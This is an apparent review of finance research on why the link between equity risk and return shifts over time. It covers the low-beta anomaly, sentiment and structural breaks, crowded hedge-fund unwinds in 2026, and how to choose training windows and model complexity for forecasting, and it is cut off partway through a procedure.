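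In later American data, the relation between risk and return is flat rather than reversed. Antoniou, Doukas and Subrahmanyam (2014), in *Investor Sentiment, Beta, and the Cost of Equity Capital*, sorted shares into ten groups by beta each year from 1966 to 2010. The lowest-beta group returned 0.90% a month and the highest-beta group 0.89%, although shares in the highest group were nearly twice as volatile. Even with 45 years of data, the true slope is quite uncertain. A regression on beta alone gave an estimate of 0.31 percentage points a month per unit of beta, with a standard error of about 0.30, which is compatible with both a slope of zero and one equal to the market's average excess return.

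Whether riskier shares have earned less in recent years depends on which shares one looks at. Leote de Carvalho, Andreis and Laplénie (2025), in *The Case for Low-Risk Equity Investing*, simulated international portfolios from January 2011 to April 2025, sorting the shares in each sector into ten groups by volatility. The least volatile group returned 9.1% a year with a beta of 0.74, and the most volatile returned 6.3% with a beta of 1.50, a fall of 3.7 percentage points per unit of beta. Returns did not fall steadily across the groups, and the fifth earned slightly less than the riskiest. The simulation ignores trading costs, and all three researchers work for BNP Paribas Asset Management, which sells low-risk funds. Over nearly the same years, another reasonable sample gave the opposite result, with the S&P 500 High Beta index beating the Low Volatility index by 1.5 percentage points a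 year.

Low-risk shares have also performed poorly since 2020. The lowest-risk portfolio that Leote de Carvalho and colleagues tested returned less than the MSCI World index after that year. Acadian's *Low-Volatility Investing* reports that American low-beta shares had some of their worst returns relative to the market in at least 60 years, with the largest shortfalls when prices surged in 2020–2021 and 2023. Acadian, an asset manager, still recommends low-volatility investments, so it had little reason to exaggerate the losses.

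Most published patterns in share returns have weakened, which is another reason to discount the older figures. In *What Useful Alphas?*, Chen and Welch (2026) examined about 200 of these patterns by comparing portfolios that buy the favoured shares and sell the others short. The median portfolio earned 0.48% a month up to 2005. From 2006, among the larger companies that make up 90% of the market's value, it earned 0.07% a month before trading costs. The patterns' t-statistics had a variance of 1.09. Luck alone would produce a variance of 1, so only about 8% of the variation between patterns reflected real differences. Chen and Welch give no separate figure for low-beta shares, but a forecaster who expects the low-volatility anomaly to continue at its historical size is assuming that it avoided a decline that affected most published patterns.

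Long-run data support the claim that riskier shares have earned little or no extra return for their risk. They seem to earn less than safer shares only in some periods, which raises the question of whether those periods can be predicted.

### Conditions that come before a reversal

Antoniou and colleagues tested whether investor sentiment could help predict when riskier assets would earn less. They used Baker and Wurgler's index, which combines six signs of enthusiasm for shares, including trading volume, the number of companies going public and the first-day gains on new issues. Baker and Wurgler first removed the part of each series that economic conditions could explain. Antoniou and colleagues called a month optimistic if the index had been positive in the previous year, and pessimistic if it had been negative.

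| Months, 1966–2010 | Lowest-beta tenth | Highest-beta tenth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 540 | 0.90% | 0.89% | −0.01 |
| 276 after pessimism | 0.79% | 1.88% | +1.09 |
| 264 after optimism | 1.01% | −0.15% | −1.16 |

The flat average thus combines two steep slopes of opposite sign. Both differences are statistically significant, and they persist when the regressions control for company size, the ratio of book value to market price, and past returns.

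Something other than the market's return must have lowered the returns of high-beta shares after periods of optimism. The ten groups still returned an average of 0.66% a month in those periods. The betas of the extreme groups differ by about 1, so for the market's return alone to explain a difference of −1.16 percentage points, the market would have had to trail Treasury bills by more than 1% a month. Treasury bills would then have had to pay about 1.8% a month, or over 20% a year.

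High-beta shares grouped in optimistic periods had outperformed low-beta shares by 62% over the two years ending a year before the groups were formed. For groups formed in pessimistic periods, the gap was 10% and not statistically significant. A model fitted to the two years with the 62% gap would have learned a steep positive slope between beta and return, and would have applied it as the slope turned negative.

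An investor could not have traded on the index exactly as the study used it. The index's weights come from a statistical procedure applied to the whole sample, so the value for 1970 depends partly on data from 2010. Antoniou and colleagues acknowledge this and get similar results with the University of Michigan's consumer confidence survey, which makes it less likely that using later data to set the weights created the pattern.

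Other research uses volatility or economic uncertainty in place of sentiment. It usually tests a betting-against-beta portfolio, which buys low-beta shares and sells high-beta shares short, scaling up the low-beta side until the two betas match. *The volatility puzzle of the beta anomaly* (2025) reports that such portfolios earn higher risk-adjusted returns after months of below-median market volatility. *Economic Uncertainty and the Beta Anomaly* also finds the anomaly when uncertainty is low. According to *When low beta stocks stop working*, an article on that research, high-beta shares outperformed when uncertainty was high. This evidence suggests that a forecast made in a calm market should not assume that a past reward for beta will continue.

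Cotter and Salvador's results seem to contradict this, but they concern a different relation. They ask whether the market as a whole earns more at times when its variance is higher, and they let the answer depend on a hidden state $s$, calm or turbulent:

$$r_{m,t} = \lambda_{0,s} + \lambda_{1,s}\,\sigma^2_{m,t} + \lambda_{2,s}\,\sigma_{mb,t} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $r_{m,t}$ is the market's excess return, $\sigma^2_{m,t}$ is its variance estimated from earlier months, and $\sigma_{mb,t}$ is its covariance with government bonds. The coefficient $\lambda_1$ is the extra return per unit of variance. The method estimates the coefficients for each state together with the probabilities of switching between states.

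In the calm state, which covered 71–77% of months, $\lambda_1$ was positive and significant. In the turbulent state it was mostly insignificant, but it was significantly negative when the S&P 500 was used as the market. A single-state model gave a positive but insignificant estimate because the turbulent months obscured the relation. Cotter and Salvador add that a sample with many turbulent months could produce a significantly negative estimate. The sign a forecaster finds therefore depends on the mix of states in the training window.

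The negative estimate means that, within turbulent periods, higher variance went with lower returns. The market's expected return in those periods could still be positive. Cotter and Salvador sorted months into states using the whole sample, so an investor at the time would have been less sure which state the market was in. Their result concerns the market over time, so it can hold alongside a weak reward for beta across shares in calm periods. A model that uses both market volatility and share betas needs to keep the two relations separate.

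### Rival explanations

The oldest explanation is that many investors cannot borrow, or can borrow only at high rates. Someone who wants more exposure than the market offers then buys high-beta shares instead of borrowing to buy ordinary ones. This raises the price of high-beta shares and lowers their expected return. In the standard version of the theory,

$$E[R_i] - R_f = \psi + \beta_i\,(E[R_m] - R_f - \psi)$$

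where $\psi$ measures how tightly the borrowing limits bind. With a market premium of 6% and $\psi$ = 2%, a share with a beta of 0.5 has an expected excess return of 4% instead of 3%, and one with a beta of 1.5 has 8% instead of 9%. The slope falls from 6 to 4. It stays positive as long as investors dislike risk, so borrowing limits can account for a flat relation but not for the clear reversal after optimism.

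The evidence for this theory is mixed. *Economic Uncertainty and the Beta Anomaly* finds that, when uncertainty is low, the anomaly is significant among shares that actively managed mutual funds hold heavily, but not among those that hedge funds hold. The theory predicts this difference, because most mutual funds can borrow little and most hedge funds can borrow freely. As the theory also predicts, the anomaly is concentrated in periods when limits on borrowing were probably tighter. However, *The volatility puzzle of the beta anomaly* notes that the theory implies higher Sharpe ratios for betting against beta when volatility is high, whereas the actual ratios were lower.

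When optimists overprice risky shares, those shares can go on to earn less than safer ones. Antoniou and colleagues argue that inexperienced investors, who prefer high-beta shares, enter the market in good times and mostly stay out in bad times. Mutual funds took in new money worth 0.61% of their assets in optimistic months, compared with 0.39% in pessimistic months. In optimistic periods, small traders were also net buyers of high-beta shares and net sellers of low-beta shares, though the difference was only weakly significant.

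Hong and Sraer (2016), in *Speculative Betas*, reach a similar prediction from investors' disagreement about the market, without assuming that investors as a group are too optimistic. High-beta shares depend most on how the market does, so investors disagree most about their value. Pessimists who cannot sell short stay away, and the optimists set the price. When disagreement is low, the slope should be positive. *Beta × Forecast Dispersion* (2023) finds the same pattern across companies, with a positive slope where analysts agree about earnings and a negative slope where they disagree.

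Some investors may also buy volatile shares as they would lottery tickets, accepting a poor average return for a small chance of a very large one. This would lower returns on shares with high company-specific volatility, whatever their beta. In *Absolving beta of volatility's effects*, Liu, Stambaugh and Yuan (2018) trace the beta anomaly to this kind of volatility, which tends to be high in high-beta shares. But they find that higher company-specific volatility goes with lower alphas only among overpriced shares. Among underpriced shares it goes with higher alphas, which a general taste for lotteries would not predict. The beta anomaly was significant only among overpriced shares, and only when overpricing was likely and beta was closely correlated with company-specific volatility.

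*The volatility puzzle of the beta anomaly* finds that none of these explanations accounts for the difference between calm and volatile months, which remains after controls for mispricing, lottery preferences, disagreement and sentiment. The paper proposes instead that institutions move from high-beta to low-beta shares when volatility rises. This would raise the price of low-beta shares and reduce their later returns, and the paper estimates that the effect is large enough to explain the difference.

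Cederburg and O'Doherty doubt that there is an anomaly to explain. The usual alpha assumes that a portfolio's beta is constant, but the beta of a portfolio that buys high-beta shares and sells low-beta ones changes a great deal. Early in the postwar period, the betas of the 5th and 95th percentiles of American shares were about 1.5 apart. In the 1990s and early 2000s they were about 3 apart. If the capital asset pricing model holds at every moment, the alpha calculated with a constant beta is still approximately

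$$\alpha \approx \mathrm{Cov}(\beta_t, \mu_t) - \frac{\bar\mu}{\sigma_m^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\beta_t, \sigma^2_{m,t})$$

where $\mu_t$ is the market's expected excess return at time $t$ and $\bar\mu$ is its average. Suppose that half the time the portfolio's beta is 0.5 and the market's premium is 9%, and the other half its beta is 1.5 and the premium is 3%. The portfolio has an expected return of 4.5% in both states, exactly as the model requires. But with an average beta of 1 and an average premium of 6%, it appears to have an alpha of −1.5%.

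Cederburg and O'Doherty found that the portfolio's beta was high when the market was volatile and when dividend yields were low, which tends to precede low market returns. Once they let beta vary with such conditions, the negative alpha disappeared.

Antoniou and colleagues are sceptical of explanations based on time-varying betas. They cite Lewellen and Nagel's argument that the covariance between beta and the market's premium cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations, and that realistic values are too small to explain most anomalies. In the example above, beta had to vary by half a unit and the premium by three percentage points, with perfect negative correlation, to produce 1.5 points of alpha. Cederburg and O'Doherty's formula has a second term, for volatility, which can be large. Yet neither term produces a negative slope in expected returns, because the slope equals the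 market's premium at every moment. Time-varying betas may well explain why the long-run relation looks too flat, but they cannot explain its reversal after optimism unless the market's premium was negative at those times.

### Consequences for a model that extrapolates the slope

If every reversal comes from a falling market, the model should use a long-run estimate of the market's premium and should not start predicting low returns for risky shares after a crash. If borrowing limits are the cause, the model will get the sign of the relationship between beta and returns right but overestimate its slope, even with a century of market returns, because the reward for beta is smaller than the premium. If the shares' own volatility is the cause, the model needs that volatility as a separate input. Otherwise it will wrongly attribute the low returns of volatile shares to beta.

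If Cederburg and O'Doherty are right, forecasts need current values of both beta and the market risk premium. A model that multiplies an old beta by an average premium will overestimate returns on high-beta shares when their betas are highest.

Overpricing is the most dangerous case because it puts the steepest slopes in the training data shortly before a reversal. In the regressions of Antoniou and colleagues, the slope was 1.46 points a month per unit of beta after pessimism and −0.88 after optimism. A model that always forecasts the overall average of 0.31 is wrong by about 1.2 points in either state. A model that extrapolates the last state's slope is exactly right if the state persists and wrong by 2.3 points if it changes, which makes its squared error four times that of the constant forecast. Extrapolation therefore has the smaller average squared error only if the state persists more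 than three times out of four, even with perfect estimates of both slopes.

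## Why the relation between risk and return changes over time

Extrapolating the latest slope of return against risk works only while the conditions behind it last, and how long they last depends on what caused them. The relation changes when investor sentiment swings, when the economy or government policy changes, when investors learn a pattern and trade on it, and when funds with the same holdings all have to sell.

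### Breaks in the economy and in policy

A financial crisis or a new approach to interest rates can change the extra return that investors demand for holding risky shares. A share's price is roughly its next dividend divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth rate of dividends. If the required return falls by a point over ten years, narrowing that gap from 4% to 3%, the price rises by a third relative to dividends, which adds about 2.9 percentage points a year to returns. A model fitted to that decade will predict high returns, although the return investors can now expect is a point lower than it was at the start.

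Smith and Timmermann (2021), in *Have Risk Premia Vanished?*, looked for such changes, or breaks, in the monthly returns of 23,664 American shares between January 1950 and June 2018. Their method initially assumes that a break comes every 20 years on average, then uses the returns to calculate how probable each number and set of dates is. The probability of four breaks was about 75%, and the most likely dates were July 1972, October 1981, June 2001 and October 2008.

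One share's returns are too noisy to show when a break happened. If its expected return falls by 0.5 percentage points a month and its own noise has a standard deviation of 10% a month, the standard error of its average return after two years is about 2 points, four times the size of the change. If 1,000 shares change in the same month and their noise is independent, the standard error of their combined average is only 0.06 points, and the change is obvious. The noise must be independent because averaging across shares does not remove the movements they have in common.

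Smith and Timmermann therefore need to separate common movements from the rest. Their model is

$$r_{i,t} = \alpha_{i,k} + r_{z,t} + \lambda_k' X_{i,t-1} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

where $k$ numbers the regimes between breaks and $r_{z,t}$ is the part of month $t$'s return that all shares have in common. $X$ lists each share's beta, size, ratio of book value to market price, and momentum, and $\lambda_k$ holds the premia for those four characteristics. The alphas, the premia and the volatility of the noise $\varepsilon$ are constant within a regime and can all change at a break.

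The term $r_{z,t}$ removes only movements that affect every share equally. When the market falls, high-beta shares fall more than low-beta shares, and that difference stays in the noise. Smith and Timmermann tested whether the noise was still correlated across shares, and the result was just short of significant at the 5% level (a statistic of 1.89 against a threshold of 1.96). But the test averages over all pairs of shares, so positive correlations between high-beta shares can cancel negative ones between high-beta and low-beta shares.

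The estimated premia look too precise. In the last regime, the market premium is 4.6% with a t-statistic of 4.8, which implies a standard error of about 1 point. With the 14% volatility that the paper estimates for those years, Merton's formula gives a standard error of 4.5 points for a period that short.

The break dates are probably more reliable than the premia, because volatility also changed and is much easier to measure. The average volatility specific to individual shares nearly tripled in 1972, from under 10% a year, and fell from almost 40% to just under 25% in 2008. This average can be estimated from a single month of returns on 1,000 shares with a standard error of about 2% of its value.

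Smith and Timmermann's explanations for the breaks fit some of the dates only loosely. They connect the first two breaks with the oil shocks and a change in Federal Reserve policy, but the oil embargo began 15 months after the first break (July 1972), and the Federal Reserve changed course in 1979, two years before the second. The later dates fit the collapse of technology shares and the global financial crisis better.

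| Yearly premium for | 1950–1972 | In between | 2008–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, in a model without the other three | 6–6.5% | 5.4–5.7% from 1981 | 3.5% |
| Small size | over 4% | below 1% from 1981, near zero from 2001 | 0.4% |
| Value (high book value relative to price) | over 3.5% | falling at each break | 1.3% |
| Momentum | 4% | about 1% after 1972, then rising to 2% | 3.6% |

The size and value premia in the last regime are not significantly different from zero. Smith and Timmermann (2022), in the published version of *Have risk premia vanished?*, add that the investment premium had also faded, while the profitability premium remained significant.

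The market premium fell but stayed positive in every regime. Breaks like these would therefore make a model overestimate the reward for beta, but they would not explain a reversed slope.

Confidence in even the clearest declines should depend on the method. Smith and Timmermann report that Fama and French found a drop in the value premium among large companies from 4.3% a year in 1963–1991 to 0.6% afterwards, but could not reject the hypothesis that it had never changed. Smith and Timmermann split their own data at the same date, estimated a smaller drop, from 3.4% to 1.5%, and called the evidence overwhelming. Their greater confidence comes from using a panel, and is justified only if the panel's noise is independent.

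Smith and Timmermann also examined 95 characteristics in each of five regimes. Twenty-four had a significant premium in at least one regime, but only beta had one in all five. A model that assumed constant premia selected 16 characteristics, many of which had mattered only for a while.

Investors may also demand higher returns for bearing the instability itself. Smith and Timmermann measured each share's exposure to instability by forecasting its return with a model that allows for breaks and subtracting the forecast from a model that doesn't. The fifth of shares with the highest values earned 3.4% a year more than the fifth with the lowest (t-statistic 2.33). They interpret this gap in returns as compensation for risk. It could also mean that the model with breaks forecasts better, since the measure is high when that model predicts the higher return. However, a version of the measure that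 ignores the sign of the difference between the forecasts was also significantly related to returns, which is evidence against this second explanation.

Small companies were six to seven times as sensitive to breaks as large ones. Among industries, telecommunications was the most sensitive, followed by utilities. Utilities usually have low betas, so a portfolio chosen to be safe when the market falls can still be exposed to a change in premia.

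Nobody foresaw the four break dates, and the premia in the table were calculated from the whole sample. Reacting afterwards still had some value. In a test that used only data available at the time, an investor with moderate risk aversion gained the equivalent of about 2 percentage points of guaranteed return a year by allowing for breaks. The model moved money out of the industries that a break had affected first, such as oil after 1973 and financial companies after 2008. However, breaks now spread across industries faster, which leaves less time to react.

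### Patterns that investors trade away

When investors learn that a certain kind of share is cheap, they buy it until the extra return is gone. Suppose a share costs 100 and is expected to be worth 110 in a year. Its expected return is 10%, but 8% would be fair for its risk. Buyers push the price up to 101.85, where the expected return is 8%. Anyone who already held the share makes an extra 1.85% from the price rise. The pattern therefore looks most profitable while it is disappearing, and a model trained on those returns will predict that they continue.

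McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured how much the returns to 97 published predictors fell after the original studies. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A predictor that earned 1% a month in the original sample would have earned 0.74% and then 0.42%.

McLean and Pontiff treat the first drop as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting, and attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the research. Returns fell less among volatile and illiquid shares, where such trading is harder. This supports their explanation, since overfitting alone would not obviously produce the difference.

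Chen and Welch's near-zero median return for larger companies suggests that the decline has gone further since. The cause is harder to establish for a single pattern. Smith and Timmermann estimate that the size premium fell from 4.2% a year before the end of 1981 to 0.65% afterwards. Researchers had published the size effect at about that time, but Smith and Timmermann's second general break also falls in 1981, so the timing cannot separate the effect of publication from the effect of the economy.

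*Global Factor Premiums* (Baltussen, Swinkels and van Vliet, 2019) is more optimistic. It examines patterns such as value, momentum and betting against beta in shares, bonds, currencies and commodities over 217 years, and finds limited decay outside the original samples. Most of those years came before modern research on the patterns, so the result is good evidence that the patterns were not just coincidences in the original samples, but weaker evidence about what happens to them once many investors know of them.

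Whether a pattern disappears should also depend on why it exists. If a share is mispriced, buyers can correct the price and keep the profit. If a share has a higher average return because it loses heavily in recessions, buyers have to accept those losses, and many won't, even when they know the average return. This may be why the market premium has lasted while the size premium has not. The low returns of high-beta shares after periods of optimism look like mispricing, so a model that learns to avoid them at such times could lose its advantage if enough investors do the same.

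A forecaster thus also has to account for the money other forecasters invest. Suppose a pattern earns 6% a year when nobody trades on it, and every $10 billion invested in it lowers that return by one percentage point. A model fitted to the early data predicts 6%. If others with the same data have already invested $40 billion, the pattern now earns 2%. A longer history or a better algorithm would estimate the 6% more precisely, but the pattern no longer earns that. The forecaster needs to know how much money is following the same forecast, and price data don't show this amount.

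Once a pattern in returns is published, its extra return can be expected to shrink towards zero as investors trade on it, but the speed of the decline is unpredictable. A forecaster could reasonably cut the historical return of a published pattern by half or more, but would be guessing at the right cut for any particular pattern.

McLean and Pontiff also found that after a predictor was published, its returns became more correlated with those of other published predictors, as one would expect if the same investors had started trading on all of them. This means that a loss on one predictor can spread to others.

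### Crowded positions and forced selling

Suppose a fund has $100 million of capital from its investors and holds $400 million of shares, and its lenders let it hold at most four times its capital. If the shares fall by 5%, the fund loses $20 million. It then has $380 million of shares and $80 million of capital, so it has to sell $60 million of shares, or 16% of its holdings, to get back to the limit. Its sales lower the price of those shares, and some other funds that own them must then sell too.

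Limits based on volatility can force sales even without a loss. A fund that keeps its expected daily swings constant has to halve its position when volatility doubles.

Many systematic funds, which choose shares by computer model, buy some shares and short others. When they reduce these positions, they sell shares they own and buy back shares they have shorted. This lowers the prices of the shares they still own and raises the prices of those they are still shorting, so they can lose money even when the market as a whole barely moves.

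Systematic funds had setbacks in summer 2025 and in early January 2026, although they did well overall in the year to July 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *美股动量策略“血流成河”* (2026). Another setback began in late June. Goldman Sachs data in a second Chinese report, 鲍, in *动量崩塌、韩股巨震，量化基金面临2025年8月以来最惨回撤！*, put the loss at 3.6% between June 22 and July 8, the worst since August 2025. Most of it came from shares that the funds had sold short. (The weekly losses of 3.1% and 2.1% in 金融界 seem too large to fit with either report's figures for the year so far, so the cumulative loss is the safer number.)

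Momentum was the main source of these losses. Momentum investors buy recent winners, which in 2026 were mostly volatile technology shares, such as those of AI chipmakers, though recent winners are not always risky. 金融界 reports that low-volatility shares gained while momentum fell in early July, whereas rallies in junk shares had triggered some of the earlier setbacks. Junk shares are shares in weak companies and are usually volatile.

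A model that favours risky assets gains when junk shares rally and funds that have shorted them lose, but it loses along with the funds when popular, volatile winners fall. Forced selling therefore has no fixed effect on the risk-return slope. A forecaster who had learned from the junk rallies that risky shares do well when systematic funds are in trouble would have been wrong in July 2026.

July was hedge funds' worst month relative to the S&P 500 in more than 20 years, according to Goldman Sachs data in *Sämsta månaden på 20 år för hedgefonder* (Stenlund, 2026). In October, funds that aim to be independent of the market lost 2.48%, while the S&P 500 lost 0.87%, according to PivotalPath data in Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*. The article attributes losses among equity funds to the unwinding of crowded AI positions and a reversal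 in momentum.

Different kinds of fund also began to lose money on the same days. Stock pickers, systematic funds and multi-strategy funds each fell by more than 0.8% on three days in 2026 (February 4, July 28 and October 15), according to Goldman Sachs data in *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). There had been no such day between the start of the COVID pandemic and the end of 2025.

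The losses were modest next to the gains that many of the funds had made earlier in the year:

| Period in 2026 | Funds | Return | Year to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 22 – July 8 | Systematic long-short | −3.6% | +10.8% |
| June 22 – July 8 | Stock pickers | −2.2% | +15.5% |
| Week to October 15 | Stock pickers | −2.9% | +14.3% |
| October | Millennium | −2.3% | +5.7% |
| October | Balyasny | −3.4% | −2.7% |
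| October | D. E. Shaw Composite | +0.7% | +16% |

Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* summarizes Bloomberg's reporting on individual firms' October results. Renaissance Technologies, a well-known quantitative firm, gained 6% that month, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*. Losses evidently depended more on what a firm's computer model had bought than on whether the firm used one.

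Trend followers have a related weakness. They buy markets that have been rising and sell those that have been falling, so they are vulnerable to reversals. *Trend followers search for answers after a year to forget* (Mannix, 2025) describes attempts to reduce this vulnerability after a poor 2025.

It is hard to say how much of the autumn's losses came from forced selling, because bad news about AI would have hurt every fund that owned AI shares even if none had been forced to sell. Unlike bad news, forced sales push prices below what the shares are worth, so prices should recover afterwards. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds turn bearish on momentum stocks as AI selloff deepens* reports JPMorgan's observation that heavy hedge-fund selling in a falling market had usually preceded a rebound within a month, but that none had come by late November. This is some evidence that bad news was the main cause,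 although continued selling by other funds could also have delayed a rebound.

Funds that cut their holdings when volatility rises had sold about $400 billion of shares since mid-October, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*, published on November 25. Goldman Sachs expected trend followers to sell another $68 billion over the following five trading days.

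Sales that follow fixed rules can thus be partly predictable a few days ahead. Over longer periods, an investor can see that positions are crowded but cannot tell when they will unwind. Hedge funds' holdings of momentum shares reached a multiyear high in June 2026, shortly before the first losses, but an investor who sold as soon as holdings looked high could have missed months of gains.

### Gradual, recurring and unprecedented changes

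When the relation changes gradually, as when a pattern weakens after publication, recent data are more useful than old data. The forecaster still has to measure the change before it goes much further, and market returns alone are too noisy to reveal a slow decline in the market premium.

Even with hindsight, it can be hard to tell a gradual change from a sudden one. Smith and Timmermann found that the returns in their data were about 86 times as probable under a model with sudden breaks as under one whose premia drift a little each month. But in their drift model, the noise has the same volatility for all shares and dates. Since volatility changed so much, the comparison may mainly reflect that change, and be weaker evidence of whether the premia changed suddenly or gradually.

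Recessions, waves of optimism and the unwinding of crowded positions recur, so a model can learn from earlier cases if its inputs identify the condition. A short training window suits gradual change but may exclude those cases. The momentum premium fell from 4% to about 1% and later returned to 3.6%, so even an apparent break can be temporary.

If a change has no precedent in the training data, forecasters cannot predict what follows by choosing a different training window or adding a description of current conditions. They can only limit the losses from a wrong forecast. Whether a change is unprecedented depends partly on how far back the data go. The 2008 crisis was new to a model trained on data from 1981–2007, but a model trained on data from 1926 onward could have learned from the banking failures of the 1930s.

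Some events have only a few precedents. According to 鲍, South Korea's stock exchange had halted all trading six times in 2026 by early July, and only twelve times in total since the rule began in 2000. A model trained on data up to 2025 would have had six halts to learn from, too few for it to learn much about a year with so many.

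## Choosing the length of history and the complexity of the model

A longer history gives a model more cases to learn from, but it also includes periods when risk and return were related differently. The right length also depends on the model, because a flexible model with many parameters needs more data than a simple one.

### Keeping or dropping old data

Pesaran and Timmermann studied this choice in 2007 for linear models after a structural break. As Capponi and colleagues summarize the result, the best window balances the bias from data before the break against the noise from using only data after it. The simplest case is estimating an average return. Suppose the true average changed by $d$ a total of $v$ years ago, and the forecaster also uses $m$ years from before the change. With a yearly volatility of $\sigma$, the expected squared error is

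$$\left(\frac{m}{m+v}\right)^2 d^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m+v}$$

If the market premium fell from 6% to 3% five years ago and volatility is 16%, estimating the current premium from the last five years alone gives a typical error of 7.2 percentage points. Adding the 20 years before the break biases the estimate upwards by 2.4 points but cuts the typical error to 4.0. If the premium had fallen to −6% instead, adding the same 20 years would raise the error to 10.1 points. Even then, adding just one year from before the break would reduce the error from 7.2 to 6.8.

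An investor who suspects a modest change in the premium should keep most of the old data. But a year of daily returns is enough to estimate volatility to within about 5%, so there is little reason to keep data from a calmer decade for that purpose. The same model can reasonably use decades of history for the premium and a few months for volatility.

In practice, forecasters do not know how large the change was, and often do not know when it happened. Pesaran and Pick (2011) proposed combining forecasts from several windows, so that the forecaster does not have to choose a single cut-off. For example, averaging the mean returns of the last 5, 10 and 20 years gives each of the latest five years a weight of 11.7%, each of the next five 5%, and each of the ten before that 1.7%. The combined estimate is as noisy as a plain average of 12 years.

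Bennett and Clarkson (2022), in *Time Series Prediction under Distribution Shift using Differentiable Forgetting*, let recent data determine how fast the weights fall. They give an observation that is $\tau$ days old the weight $\exp(-\eta_1\tau)$, or, in a more flexible version,

$$\exp\left(-\eta_1\tau-\eta_2\tau^2-\eta_3\log(\tau+1)\right)$$

With $\eta_1$ = 0.01 in the simple version, an observation loses half its weight in 69 days. For given values of $\eta$, they fit the model to the older data with these weights, then measure its errors on the held-out, most recent data. Gradient descent adjusts $\eta$ to reduce those errors. Finally, they refit the model to all the data, giving the held-out observations the same weight as the newest of the older ones.

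The table shows squared errors on later data. The units differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Data | All history, equal weights | Fixed recent window | Flexible forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, coefficient drifts steadily | 17.2 | 3.10 | 2.80 |
| Simulated, coefficient switches at irregular times | 4.20 | 4.63 | 4.39 |
| Simulated, coefficient never changes | 2.54 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
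| Share returns explained by three factors | 2.60 | 2.62 | 2.49 |
| Size of funds' daily price moves | 8.77 | 8.96 | 8.76 |

Giving older data less weight helped greatly under steady drift and did little harm when nothing changed. When the coefficient switched irregularly between two values, keeping all the history worked best. Weights that depend only on age cannot rise again for older data when similar conditions return.

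The gains on real data were about 4% and 0.1%. The first test explained a share's return by the factors' returns on the same day, and the second forecast the size of a move but not its direction. Neither test involved forecasting returns. Expected returns are much harder to estimate than what these tests measured, so larger gains from forecasting returns are unlikely.

The search for the weights can also fail. Under steady drift, the simple exponential version had an error of 3.00 when Bennett and Clarkson tried a grid of values for $\eta_1$, but 17.2, the same as with no forgetting, when they used gradient descent.

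### Why complex models need longer windows

Capponi and colleagues compared three models of the returns on 17 American industry portfolios. One was a ridge regression fitted to the last 64 months of data. The other two were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. One forest was fitted to the same 64 months and the other to all data since September 1987. In the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2007–2009, the ridge regression beat the forest fitted to all the data in more than half of the industries.

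They account for this with an upper bound on a model's excess error, which is its mean squared error minus that of the best possible forecast. For a model chosen from some class, such as linear regressions, and fitted to the last $k$ periods, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{excess error} \le C\left[E_0 + M^2\left(U_k + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n_k}\right) + M^2 D_k\right]$$

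Here $n_k$ is the number of observations in the window, $M$ is a limit on the size of returns and forecasts, and $C$ is a constant.

The first term, $E_0$, is misspecification, the error that even the best model in the class would make, and a richer class reduces it. The second is statistical uncertainty, in which $U_k$ measures how easily models in the class can fit random noise. For a linear regression with $d$ predictors, $U_k$ is at most proportional to $d/n_k$, and for richer classes it falls more slowly as data accumulate. The third is the error from drift, in which $D_k$ is the largest total variation distance between any period in the window and the present.

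The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. Suppose the market stays flat in 20% of months in both periods, but it used to rise in 60% and fall in 20%, and now rises in 40% and falls in 40%. The probability of a rise has changed by 0.2, and no other event's probability has changed by more, so the distance is 0.2.

This distance is a crude guide to the changes that matter most to an investor. If monthly returns are normal with a volatility of 16% a year, a fall in the premium from +6% to −6% a year produces a distance of only about 0.09. Doubling the volatility while keeping the average at zero produces 0.32. A sharper version of the bound replaces the distance with two terms, one for the squared change in expected returns at given predictor values and one for the change in the distribution of the predictors. Changing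 only the volatility of returns does not affect the first term.

A forecaster also cannot calculate a window from the bound. If daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% but can reach 10%, a distance of 0.2 makes the third term 20 times the variance of returns, far more than the error of forecasting zero. The bound is still useful for showing how the best window depends on drift and complexity.

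Capponi and colleagues work this out for a single predictor $x$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, with one observation per period. The expected return is

$$c_t x + \gamma\sin(2\pi x)$$

where the slope $c_t$ changes by $\eta$ each period and $\gamma$ is the height of a wave that a straight line cannot fit. For a linear model, the three terms are of order $\gamma^2$, $1/k$ and $k\eta$. A kernel model, which can fit smooth curves, has no misspecification, but its statistical uncertainty falls only as $k^{-2/3}$. Minimizing the sums gives a best window of order $\eta^{-1/2}$ for the linear model and $\eta^{-3/5}$ for the kernel. With $\gamma$ = 0.2 and every hidden constant set to 1, the results are:

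| Drift per period | Best linear window | Linear error | Best kernel window | Kernel error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.24 | 12 | 0.31 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.06 | 197 | 0.05 |

Faster drift shortens both windows, and this hurts the kernel more because it depends more on the data that is dropped. The linear model is better in the first row and the kernel in the second. The sharper bound gives longer windows, about 25 and 530 periods for the linear model, but the ranking of the two models doesn't change.

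No method can remove the error caused by drift in every case. Capponi and colleagues prove this with two possible presents that follow the same past. Suppose some condition, such as an oil shock, holds in 10% of observations. In the training data the return under that condition was always 0, and now it is either always +1 or always −1. Any method must make the same forecast in both cases, because the training data are identical. Forecasting 0 gives a squared error of 1 whenever the condition holds, or 0.1 on average, which equals the total variation distance between past and present. Any other forecast does worse in one of the two cases. An investor can do better only by knowing something about how markets change, for instance that the present resembles an earlier recession.

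### Choosing the model and the window together

Since nobody can observe the drift directly, Capponi and colleagues choose between models by their recent errors. Their procedure runs every month:

1. It splits the days of each past month at random, 80% for training and 20% for validation.
2. It fits many candidate models, which differ in type, settings and training window.
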